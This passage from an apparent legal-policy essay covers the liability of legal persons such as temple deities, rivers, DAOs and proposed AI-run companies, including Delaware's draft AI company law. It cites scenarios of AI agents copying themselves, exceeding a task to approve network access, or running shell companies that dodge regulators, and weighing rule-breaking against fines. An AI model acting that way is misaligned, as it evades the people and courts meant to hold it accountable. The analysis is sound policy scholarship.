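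Other claims of this kind succeeded. In 1978 the same High Court considered a claim for four deities who shared one temple and one deed of gift. The state's lawyer conceded that four human recipients would each have had an allowance. The ceiling law counted a married couple as one family, so the judge considered whether the goddess Parvati should share an allowance with the god Shiva. He concluded that the four deities could have three allowances between them even if she did, and they received the two they had claimed.

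The Supreme Court later took a similar view. In December 1950 a mahanth had given 81 acres, by separate deeds, to two deities with separate temples. A High Court judge had refused the second deity, Raja Rani, an allowance because the scriptures did not mention it. Justice Banerjee (1999), in *Ram Jankijee Deities & Ors. Vs. State of Bihar and Ors*, replied that "there cannot be any fake deity", because the test is whether people have consecrated the image. The two deities kept all but about five acres. The losers included people who held state certificates allotting them some of the land.

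Those 1950 deeds came eleven years before the ceiling law, so the donor could hardly have meant to evade it, though he may have expected some land reform. At Bodh Gaya, the division came nine years after the law. These dates distinguish the cases better than any test of the deities could. Anyone can consecrate an image, and after Banerjee's ruling a court will not ask whether the deity is genuine, so the law cannot easily limit how many such legal persons exist. A court can still ask who owned the land before, when the owner divided it, and whether one person signed for everybody.

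The evidence that landowners used deities to escape the land ceilings is thin. Bodh Gaya is a single well-documented case, and the attempt failed. *Ceiling Laws in India*, published by LBSNAA, the academy that trains India's senior civil servants, lists exemptions for religious institutions and sham transfers into other people's names as separate causes of the ceilings' disappointing results. A temple that uses an exemption is not evading the ceiling, because the legislature chose to exempt its land. The sham transfers were evasion, but most of the people who lent their names may well have been relatives or servants rather than deities.

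### When the manager sells the deity's land

There is better evidence that managers take land from deities. Bihar's religious trust board stopped sales of land belonging to 299 temples in one division and began checking the records of 5,533 acres in another, according to Editorji's *Why is Bihar govt making deities owner of temple land*. A state minister told district officers to identify land that priests and heads of monasteries had sold, so that the government could cancel the registrations.

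Many land registers named the priest, which had made such sales easier. In a case from Madhya Pradesh, the Supreme Court of India (2021) held that the deity owns the land and that the register need not name the priest who manages it. Udayavani reported that Bihar then decided to enter the deity as owner and treat the manager as an occupant on the deity's behalf. A buyer who checks the register can now see that the priest is not the owner. But the priest can still sign a bad lease as manager, and the deity's worshippers would not learn of it from the register.

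### Two guardians for the Whanganui

The Māori tribes of New Zealand's Whanganui River regard it as an ancestor and had contested the Crown's control of it for more than a century. To settle the dispute, the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person named Te Awa Tupua and gave it the parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned.

Two people fill the office of guardian, which the Act calls Te Pou Tupua and describes as the river's "human face". Tribes with interests in the river nominate one, the government nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both for three years. Both sides must agree to remove a guardian early, so the government alone cannot dismiss its own nominee for being troublesome. *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017), a joint statement by the responsible minister and the chair of the Whanganui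 tribes' trust, named Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira as the first guardians.

The guardians must act in the river's interests and publish an annual report, and the Auditor-General audits their office. The Act divides responsibility for claims over the transferred riverbed as follows.

| Where the claim comes from | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Contamination that occurred while the Crown held the land | The Crown |
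| Structures and authorised activities that were there before the transfer | The Crown keeps any liability it already had |
| Later decisions by the guardians about the land | The river, through the guardians' office |
| Something a guardian did in bad faith or outside the job | The Act gives the guardian no personal protection |

Without the rules in the first two rows, a government that owned a polluted riverbed could escape liability by making the river a legal person and giving it both the bed and the cost of the cleanup.

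The third row is weaker. The river cannot sell or mortgage the bed, so the bed is of little use to anyone claiming damages. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* also lists a $30 million fund for the river's health, $80 million in redress for the Crown's past conduct and $1 million to set up the legal framework. But the guardians must distribute the Crown's contribution to the fund through competitive grants, and only the income from it and other donations can go towards their own costs. If they cannot meet a liability connected with the land, they must notify two ministers and the trustees of the Whanganui tribes, who may help but don't have to.

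If the guardians carelessly but in good faith allowed someone to build an unsafe jetty and it collapsed, they would owe nothing personally. The injured people could claim against the river, which owns a valuable bed but might have almost no money to spend. This possible gap in compensation matters little as long as the river does little business.

The guardians also have less control over the water than the river's status suggests. Nobody needs their consent to take water from the river, dam it or discharge waste into it, and existing permits continue. They may have a say over structures on the bed, and officials making decisions under many statutes must take the river's status into account. Genesis Energy, an electricity company, appoints one of the up to 17 members of the river's strategy group. The NZ Herald reported that the guardians' first practical tests were the removal of power lines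 across the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge.

### Who would pay for a flood on the Ganges?

On 20 March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state, declared the Ganges and Yamuna and all their tributaries to be legal persons. The case began as a complaint about people occupying public land beside a canal. The judges relied on the temple cases, including the Naskar tax ruling and the 1999 decision on Raja Rani, and gave the rivers the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. They appointed three officials, including the state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, to act as the rivers' parents.

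The state government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. It pointed out that the rivers flow through several other states, where Uttarakhand's chief secretary has no authority. It also said that if the Ganges had the liabilities of a person, families of people killed in a flood might sue the chief secretary for damages, and the state might have to pay. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 7 July 2017, before anyone could test whether such a suit would succeed.

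The flood argument probably exaggerated the danger, because a guardian does not normally pay a child's debts personally, and a court would first have to decide that a river can be at fault for flooding. But the judges had given the rivers liabilities without giving them any money, and had not said where the officials' responsibility ended. New Zealand's Parliament needed several clauses and a schedule to settle the same matters for one river. Uttarakhand's objection about its borders was stronger, because officials cannot protect a river in a state where they have no authority.

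### Guardians without money on the Atrato

The Atrato River runs through Chocó, Colombia, where illegal miners dredge the riverbed for gold and use mercury to separate it. In its 2016 judgment T-622, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that the river had rights to protection and restoration. It ordered the government to appoint a guardian jointly with the Black and Indigenous communities that had brought the case, and to produce plans for cleaning the river and ending illegal mining.

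The president gave the state's half of the role to the environment ministry. Community organisations chose 14 people for the other half. These guardians can attend meetings, collect evidence and report to the court when ministries miss deadlines. The judgment gave them no budget of their own, and they cannot arrest miners or seize dredges. Armed groups that profit from the mining control parts of the river, and people who oppose them risk their lives. Illegal mining continued after the judgment.

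The ruling still gave communities a formal place in planning that they had not had before, and the ministries drew up plans with them. The miners gained nothing from the river's legal status. They had broken the law before the judgment and kept doing so because the state did not stop them.

### Evictions in Bangladesh

Bangladesh's High Court gave legal personality to the Turag, which runs past Dhaka, and to the country's other rivers in a judgment delivered between 30 January and 3 February 2019. A human rights group had sued over factories and other buildings encroaching on the Turag. The court named the National River Conservation Commission as the rivers' legal guardian and wanted people who had seized river land to lose access to bank loans and the right to stand for election.

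In the following months the government's inland water transport authority demolished several thousand structures along the rivers around Dhaka. Newspapers reported that these included shanties and small shops as well as factories and multi-storey buildings, some of which had politically connected owners. Commentators have since cited Bangladesh as an example of river rights leading to the eviction of poor settlers.

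The ruling was not the only cause of the evictions. The authority began its demolition campaign on 29 January 2019, a day before the judges began reading their judgment, and the High Court had ordered the removal of illegal structures from the same rivers as early as 2009 without calling any river a person. The judgment probably made the demolitions easier to defend. The published totals count structures, not families, so they do not show how much of the loss fell on people with nowhere else to live. Families in shacks on the bank usually have no title to the land and so little prospect of compensation, whereas a factory owner who loses a wall can hire a lawyer or move the business.

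The commission's position was weak. The statute that created it let it recommend action but not compel anyone to act. The commission published lists of more than 40,000 people and businesses that it accused of occupying river land. In October 2023 the government ended the contract of the commission's chairman, Manjur Ahmed Chowdhury, weeks after he publicly linked a minister to illegal sand dredging. Unlike the Whanganui guardians, he served at the pleasure of a government whose conduct he was supposed to question.

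### A year of rights for Lake Erie

In August 2014 poisonous algae in Lake Erie left about half a million people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for three days. Much of the pollution that feeds the algae is fertiliser and manure from farms. In February 2019 Toledo's voters approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, a change to the city's charter that gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue to defend it.

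A family farming business sued the next day, and the state of Ohio joined its case. The farm argued that it could not tell how much fertiliser would violate the lake's right to flourish. In February 2020 a federal judge agreed that the measure was too vague to be constitutional, and added that a city could not override state law in this way. Nobody ever enforced the measure. It was clear about who could act for the lake, unlike Uttarakhand's order, but it failed because it did not specify what anyone had to do.

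### Has anyone used a river to escape liability?

No well-documented case shows a polluter, company or government using a river's legal personality to shift its own debts to someone else. The Whanganui has no shareholders, and its guardians cannot pay themselves its income as dividends, so nobody can run a risky business through the river and keep the profit. The closest risk of this kind was the transfer of contaminated land, which New Zealand's Parliament dealt with in advance.

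The failures that did occur had causes other than evasion. In Uttarakhand and on the Atrato, courts assigned duties to people who lacked the money and authority to perform them. Critics rightly worry that such rulings can let a government take credit for protecting a river while spending nothing, but the polluters were no less liable than before. In Bangladesh the state enforced the law, and some of the people it evicted were too poor to resist. A drafter who treats these outcomes as evasion will look for hidden owners when the remedy is a budget or housing for evicted families.

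River rights have had some successes. The Whanganui settlement ended a long dispute on terms that both sides accepted, and Ellis (2025), in *Groundbreaking law Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, reported that it had won a global award. The award is evidence of admiration more than of cleaner water, so a ruling from Ecuador is better evidence. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. The judges could cancel the permits, so the result did not depend on a guardian with a budget. The case suggests that such rights work best against people who apply for a licence, which the illegal miners on the Atrato do not do.

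### Choosing, paying and holding a guardian to account

The people who profit from an entity should not be the only ones who can appoint or dismiss its guardian. Although the Mullick heirs were honest, the judges found that none of them could represent the idol while they were quarrelling over it. Joint appointment on the Whanganui model makes a guardian harder to remove. Outsiders should also be able to go to court when the guardian does not, as worshippers can in India. For an AI agent, those outsiders would include people it has harmed. Once they make a claim, their interests conflict with the operator's, so a court should be able to appoint someone independent to control the agent's funds from then on.

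A guardian needs money for lawyers, inspectors and ordinary expenses. The statute should name the source of that money and keep it separate from the money that pays victims. Otherwise the legal costs of each lawsuit will use up the money available to claimants. The Whanganui fund would not suit an entity that trades, because the guardians must give most of it away in grants.

The hardest choice is what the guardian should be liable for. Few sensible people would take the job if they had to pay all of the entity's debts, a concern that Uttarakhand's government fairly raised. It is reasonable to protect guardians from liability for honest mistakes when they earn no profit from the entity. An operator who controls an AI agent and collects its earnings should not have that protection.

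*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that the bundle of rights and duties could vary between AI systems. An agent with no identifiable owner might have duties like a ship's, so that a court could seize its funds. An AI that a family or community had come to regard as an elder might have protections like the Whanganui River's. This distinction is useful, but a legislature would have to stop operators from choosing the wrong bundle. The river has property that creditors cannot take, guardians who are immune if they act in good faith, and ministers who may refuse to cover its debts. A company that could obtain those terms for a trading agent would be better protected from the people the agent harmed than Carlton was from accident victims.

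## Legal status for AI agents: existing routes, bans and proposals

The operator of a trading agent may be able to put it in control of a legal person without new legislation. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law already lets someone put a program in charge of a company and then leave the company.

### A company with no members

Bayern's route uses the limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners as a corporation does but has very few rules about how to run it. The owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that can replace most of the statute's default rules. The route has four steps.

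1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder gives the company money, and perhaps the computers that run the program.
4. The founder resigns, under a clause saying that the company will continue without members.

The program now decides how a legal person spends its money, signs contracts and responds to lawsuits, although no law recognises the program itself. The fourth step is the doubtful one because, under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the statute does not list this among the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Other states, including Delaware, are stricter about companies that lose their last member.

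Critics thought judges would find some way to refuse to recognise a memberless company run by software. In a 2019 reply, Bayern argued that courts rarely overturn a structure that complies with the statute, and that his techniques would probably need to succeed in only one jurisdiction. American states generally recognise each other's companies, so a company formed in one permissive state could operate in the others. No court seems to have ruled on such a company.

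A founder who really leaves cannot collect dividends, so this is a poor way to escape liability for one's own business. A founder might get around this with an arrangement like the orphan companies that banks use to hold mortgages, licensing the program to the company and taking its profits as royalties. A judge might treat the arrangement as a sham, but an injured person would first have to find the founder.

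In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that entities without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over businesses that people run. Unlike the manager of a smuggling business, a program does not go to prison or inform on accomplices. He added that such an entity could move quickly to a more lenient jurisdiction, and that American states could not identify companies without human controllers because they did not know who controlled any company.

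The experiment with requests for anonymous companies supports LoPucki on the last point, since American sellers rarely asked for certified identification. His claim about criminals is a prediction. Somebody still has to set up the smuggling program, supply it and collect the money, and prosecutors can charge that person without any new law.

### Organisations run by blockchain software

Legislatures have also created legal forms for organisations run partly by software. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), people buy digital tokens that let them vote on how to use a common pool of money. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, count the votes and often carry out the decisions.

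The best-known statute, which Wyoming passed in 2021, lets a DAO register as a special kind of LLC, managed either by its members or by an algorithm. The founders must publish the blockchain address of the programs that run it. The 2021 version allowed management by algorithm only if the code could be updated, and it dissolved any DAO that approved no proposal and took no action for a year. The Marshall Islands followed in 2022, and Utah's law took effect in January 2024.

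The requirement that the code stay open to updates is useful because it lets someone correct a program that is causing harm. But Wyoming's ordinary LLC law does not require a company to name its owners in its founding documents or hold a minimum amount of capital. A DAO that registers there therefore gets limited liability without the two protections that matter most to accident victims.

### What happens when nobody forms a company

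Many DAOs never registered anywhere. In 2021 Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner transferred bZx, their platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, from their company to a DAO that later took the name Ooki. Kistner told users that the founders would be unable to comply when regulators asked them to, because "we've given it all to the community".

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, rejected this. In September 2022 it fined the two founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that has not formed a company. The regulator held the founders personally responsible for the association's debts because they had voted with their tokens. One of its commissioners objected that this punished people for taking part in governance.

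The regulator served its lawsuit on the DAO through a help chat box and an online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted that California law allowed a suit against the DAO, but he also had the regulator serve the founders as token holders. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because the judge heard no opposing argument. It also did not order individual voters to pay. In a separate case that year, a federal judge in San Diego let users who lost money in a theft from bZx sue token holders as partners in the business.

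The defendants did appear in the Lido case. Lido runs a service for earning rewards on cryptocurrency. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens, lost money, and sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument that Lido was only software and could not be sued. He held that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido was a general partnership, the form American law assigns by default to people who run a business together for profit. Each partner in a general partnership is liable for all of its debts.

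Chhabria let the claims proceed against three firms that had allegedly helped to run Lido, and dismissed those against a fourth because the complaint gave too little detail about its role. He did not decide whether any of them owed money. The case still shows why a company form matters to participants. An investor who helps to manage a DAO may be personally liable for all of its debts, but would normally risk only the stake if the DAO had registered as a company in Wyoming.

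The default for AI agents is similar. The law treats them as tools and holds the people and companies who use them responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian dispute over wrong advice about fares that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

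Companies also try defences that do not depend on AI having legal personality. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech, and that it provided a service to which product liability did not apply. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument when she ruled on the company's motion to dismiss in May 2025.

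### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots. In the long run, the most sophisticated of them might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Other options on the list included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register of robots, and limited liability for makers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund.

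In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against electronic personality for robots. They rejected the main argument for it, that victims would be unable to prove who was liable for a self-learning robot. They also thought company law was a bad model, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons as shields against liability for their own conduct. The collapse of the International Tin Council shows that even governments will do this. More than twenty governments and the European Economic Community had formed the council by treaty to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members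 did not owe its debts. The members later settled for £182.5 million, a fraction of what the creditors had claimed.

Chesterman gives the equivalent for AI. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car. This objection is strongest against electronic personality without any funding. The Parliament listed insurance and a compensation fund alongside personality, but as separate options, so a legislature could have adopted personality without funding it.

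By October 2020 the European Parliament had concluded that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary. The EU rewrote its product liability law instead. For products sold from 9 December 2026, software makers, like machine makers, are liable for injuries caused by defects, and victims do not have to prove carelessness.

### What the state bans cover

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four American states that have ruled out AI personality by statute. Three of them use these rules.

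- In Idaho, under a 2022 law, AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" cannot receive personhood.
- North Dakota's 2023 law excludes the same four groups from the legal definition of "person".
- Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it. The ban also covers bodies of water, land, plants and animals.

The lists reflect as much concern about legal personhood for rivers as for AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives. It finds that lawmakers used human genetics as the test for personhood, which they took from laws that made embryos legal persons. It points out that this test cannot explain why corporations are persons.

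Bans on AI personhood leave Bayern's route open, because an LLC managed by a program is still an LLC. Utah passed its ban within months of letting blockchain organisations register as legal persons. A ban would stop a court from treating a chatbot as a defendant, but Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions was rejected even though no such ban applied.

Kentucky may go a little further. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, was introducing a bill that would also prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. California already has a similar rule for lawsuits. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm on its own.

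California's rule does more for victims than a ban on personhood, because it bars the excuse a defendant would actually offer. It doesn't help when the defendant is an LLC with $5,000 in the bank, which couldn't pay a large judgment anyway.

American voters seem to favour the bans. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Some governments are moving the other way. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" the month the Delaware draft appeared.

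### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the most detailed scholarly proposal, starts from the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. In one of its examples, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of the programs approves a connection through a defence contractor's network. When FBI agents arrive three months later, some of the programs no longer exist and nobody will take responsibility for the one that gave the approval.

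Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list the human owner, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was entered there.

The owner would give an AI manager a cryptographic key, a secret code that lets others verify who authorised an action. The manager could issue more limited keys, such as one that lets a copy spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the key before dealing with the AI. Anything an AI did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act, so the company could not argue that a copy had exceeded its instructions.

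Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie each action to a human owner and also to influence AIs directly. An AI pursuing a goal needs money and computing power, so it has reason to avoid conduct that would lead a court to take them. It also has reason to share its keys only with AIs that have the same goals. The AI doesn't need to fear punishment for this to work, but it must be able to work out that it will fail without resources.

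That mechanism depends on how much the A-corp holds. Suppose breaking a rule would earn it $1.5 million, which it would spend or pay out at once, and that it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million. If the A-corp holds $10 million, its expected fine is $2 million, so it does better to obey. If it holds only $1 million, its expected loss is $0.2 million, so it does better to break the rule. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem with an AI as the manager, and a more capable AI would make this calculation more reliably.

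Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless give owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use the form. To catch abuse, they rely on existing law, under which courts could pierce the veil of an underfunded A-corp, reverse transfers that cheat creditors, and hold people liable for their own negligence or for ordering something wrongful. They want judges to apply these rules strictly, and are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

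The history of veil piercing makes this a weak safeguard. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky*, but in that case thin funding alone was not enough to make Carlton pay. On entity splitting, they answer that each new A-corp would cost something to register and fund, and that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has a valuable name and large assets to protect, and the owners of the 300 New York taxis thought it worthwhile to have 150 companies. Requiring a large enough minimum of funding for each A-corp would answer the objection better.

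Arbel and colleagues also argue that making an owner pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. Liability would not lead such an owner to take more precautions, but it can affect whether they run the agent. An owner who expects to pay for its accidents will leave it switched off when the likely harm exceeds the profit.

Two of the three authors, Salib and Goldstein (2026), make a broader case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that very capable AIs will probably have goals that people do not share, and that existing law would make conflict more likely. An AI without rights cannot enforce a bargain or keep what it earns, so it may gain more from overpowering people than from trading with them, and people have a similar reason to strike first. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries would make long-term trade more valuable to both sides.

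This argument is about preventing catastrophe, and it might hold even if some operators abused the rights. But the rights would make evasion harder to control. A court can pursue the human owner of an A-corp, whereas an AI that owned property for itself would have no owner to pursue. The operator who set it up could deny responsibility for its debts.

### Agents without an owner

Sometimes an AI agent that harms someone has no owner, so the victim has nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They propose treating such an agent as maritime law treats a ship, so that a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its core software.

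To be held to its obligations, an AI agent needs an "address", a stable identity through which others can find it. It could register with an authority or use a cryptographic identity, which would still work if no human owner could be found.

Seizing an AI agent's money is more practical than seizing its software, which is easy to copy and move. A court can freeze an account at a bank within its reach. It can also order companies to stop selling the agent computing power, which the agent has to keep buying.

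The rule also needs to guard against owners who hide. A court should treat an agent as ownerless only after a proper search, and a victim who later finds the owner should still be able to claim the rest of the damages from them. American maritime law already lets a collision victim sue both the ship and its owner.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, dispute the analogy. They argue that naming a ship or cargo as the defendant lets a court decide claims against absent or unknown owners without making the object a person. That is close to the English view since *The Indian Grace*, while the older American cases went further towards treating the ship as a person. The disagreement matters little to a victim of an ownerless agent, who needs a way to reach the agent's money under either theory.

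### Two kinds of person

Alexander and colleagues sort legal persons into two mutually exclusive groups. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the law can abolish them. Human beings exist independently of the law, which recognises them, and international lawyers call this recognition having a legal identity. Alexander and colleagues would place a river's legal personality in the first group, because the legal person is an organisation set up around the river.

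They think the law can keep treating today's AI systems as objects. For some future systems, they tentatively prefer legal identity to a fictional personality, mainly because they think it would keep the law more coherent. Whether an AI is conscious may matter to that choice, but it matters little to who pays for the harm it causes.

The distinction is useful against evasion because a state can dissolve a company that harms people and distribute its assets, whereas an entity with legal identity would have rights to due process and continued existence that lawmakers could not easily remove. An operator could use those rights to resist claims. A drafter who wants only to let an AI hold money and answer lawsuits should therefore use the company form and state that it confers no other rights.

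In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Alexander and Simon answer part of this concern. They argue that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with fundamental rights, as long as the system's state was saved so that the suspension could be reversed. Suspension would stop further harm, but people already harmed would still need someone to compensate them.

Blycha and colleagues would keep AI systems as legal objects and register each one to an identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against legal rules as they happened, and the agent's authority could be withdrawn. This deals with tracing as well as the A-corp does, without creating a new kind of company. But that legal person may be a company with no assets, so the register would also have to identify a human being behind it, and the owner would still need insurance.

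### The case against any AI personality

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Businesses can already trade through software without it, because American law recognises contracts that electronic agents make for their users. If AI systems did become legal persons, he expects engineers to build autonomy into them and then disclaim control, so that the AI's legal status would protect the engineers from liability as a company protects its shareholders. He would accept companies set up for AI systems if the limits on liability were transparent and ordinary company law applied.

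Supporters of robot rights compare them to corporate rights. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, accept the comparison but think it is the reason to refuse robot rights, since corporate rights have mainly strengthened owners against workers, consumers and voters. The history of limited liability gives this argument some support, although companies also made credit cheaper and shared investment possible.

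Hoel and Aguirre focus on companies run entirely by machines. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, summarises their scenario, in which thousands of such companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator acts against one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

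Human owners already do most of this. Johnson & Johnson refiled a bankruptcy within hours, and tanker owners rename ships and change flags. Machines would make these tactics cheaper and faster, and Hoel and Aguirre add that using machines would remove the threat of prison. A company run by machines would weigh the profit from breaking a rule only against the fine. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent from millions of pages of an AI's reasoning, some of it in forms that people cannot read.

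Another worry is that an AI running an American company could spend money to influence elections, as such companies are allowed to do (Hoel 2026, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*). A legislature could bar AI-run companies from political spending, but courts might strike down the ban because companies have a constitutional right to spend money this way.

The prison argument applies best to a company that has no human controller, or whose controller is out of reach. Whoever sets up a machine-run company to commit fraud can still go to jail, and managers of ordinary companies seldom go to jail after an accident. Markovic also notes that Hoel and Aguirre argue for one side. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published Brakel's essay against AI personhood, so the two works are not independent.

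Hoel and Aguirre propose letting a company form or do business only if a known person really controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, and more liability for developers whose agents reason in ways people can't read.

They admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to serve as the accountable human. Corporate service firms already supply directors to companies they know little about, and such a person may have no assets worth claiming. A requirement for a named human therefore needs an insurance requirement beside it, so that victims can be paid as well as prosecutors helped.

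They also have not settled how far a state can restrict companies formed elsewhere. One suggestion is for the Financial Action Task Force to update its standards so that banks shut out machine-run companies. But banks did little to screen out risky shell companies in the account-opening experiment. A bank would have a stronger reason to check if it had to pay part of the damages whenever it held an account for an AI-run company with no human controller and no valid insurance.

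## Testing a draft law: Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Since April 2026, an AI agent has set the prices, chosen the stock and hired the staff at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. American law has no type of company designed for such a business. Delaware has drafted a law to create one, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose legal manager would be an AI agent.

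A resolution asked Delaware's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. When the investor Mark Cuban posted in April that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported. The 36-page draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, and legislators will probably not consider it before 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it includes a tax.

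### How the test would work

AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its ordinary rules. Applications would go to a committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the Secretary of State, who chairs it. The committee would usually decide within 30 days, and rejected applicants could not appeal. The committee could waive state regulations and licensing rules if the agency that enforces them agreed, but it could not waive criminal or consumer protection law.

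The applicant must be a Delaware company or other entity, not an individual. It becomes the AIC's single owner, which the draft calls the "member", and must swear that it can switch the agent off. The AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. A reporter asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the main drafter, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He answered "fair enough", but did not think a company would, according to Spotlight Delaware.

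The programme would last 30 months and each test up to 24. An AIC could do business only with other entities, so it could not sell to consumers. That protects consumers as buyers, but an agent can hurt people it never deals with, for example by leaking a stranger's medical records. Applicants must describe the risks to such people, but the draft gives those people no fund to claim on and no priority over other creditors.

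The whole Act expires 36 months after enactment, and the state may take six of those months to start the programme. If it does, the programme and the Act end together, six months before the committee's final report is due, so legislators would have to decide whether to extend the Act without that report. The draft also has no rule for AICs still trading when the Act expires, or for people with unpaid claims against them.

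### What the owner must put in

Under § 81-303, the owner's protection depends on whether the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm happened. To qualify, an AIC must

- be able to continue as a going concern;
- have sufficient capital for its business;
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
- have assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount;
- hold at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities.

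The Secretary of State sets the minimum. The draft contains no figure or formula and does not require the Secretary to consider how dangerous the business is.

The minimum capital requirement improves on the ordinary Delaware LLC, which has none. The owner cannot meet the minimum with a loan, as Aron Salomon might have done, because a loan adds as much to the AIC's liabilities as to its assets. Money in a pledged bank account does not count as cash. If the AIC falls short, the owner must add more, and creditors can sue the owner for the missing contribution.

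But most of these conditions take little account of future accidents. An accident that might happen next year is not a debt today, so a company that could never pay for one can still be solvent and hold the minimum in cash. Only the requirement of "sufficient capital" for the business clearly allows a court to consider what the agent might do, and judges would apply it after an accident.

In return for these contributions, the owner gets broader protection from liability than an LLC's owner does. If the AIC is adequately funded, its owner is not liable merely because the AIC was its "instrumentality", a word American judges use when they pierce the veil, or "under principles of agency law". The agency exemption matters more, because a business is normally liable for what its agent does within its authority, and courts have treated AI tools in much the same way. An owner who moved an AI agent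 into an AIC would escape at least some of that liability.

The shield has exceptions for fraud, for a "willful violation of law" and for business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines a willful violation broadly, to include one by an owner who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. Carelessness alone is not an exception, so an owner who released a poorly tested agent to do lawful work within the AIC's stated purpose would not owe the AIC's debts, although victims might still sue the owner for its own negligence.

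### How money could leave

An AIC may not pay profits to its owner if the payment would leave it underfunded. The owner must return such a payment only if they knew it broke the rule. Because the AI agent may decide on payments, an owner who never looks at the accounts is less likely to have to return the money than one who does. Roman masters who knew nothing of their slaves' trading had a similar advantage.

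The right to recover improper payments belongs to the AIC, and under § 81-702 only the owner may sue in the AIC's name. Until a receiver or bankruptcy trustee takes over, the owner would have to sue itself to recover the payments or to enforce the duties of loyalty and care it owes the AIC. Creditors can enforce missing contributions directly, and one more sentence in the draft could let them recover improper payments too.

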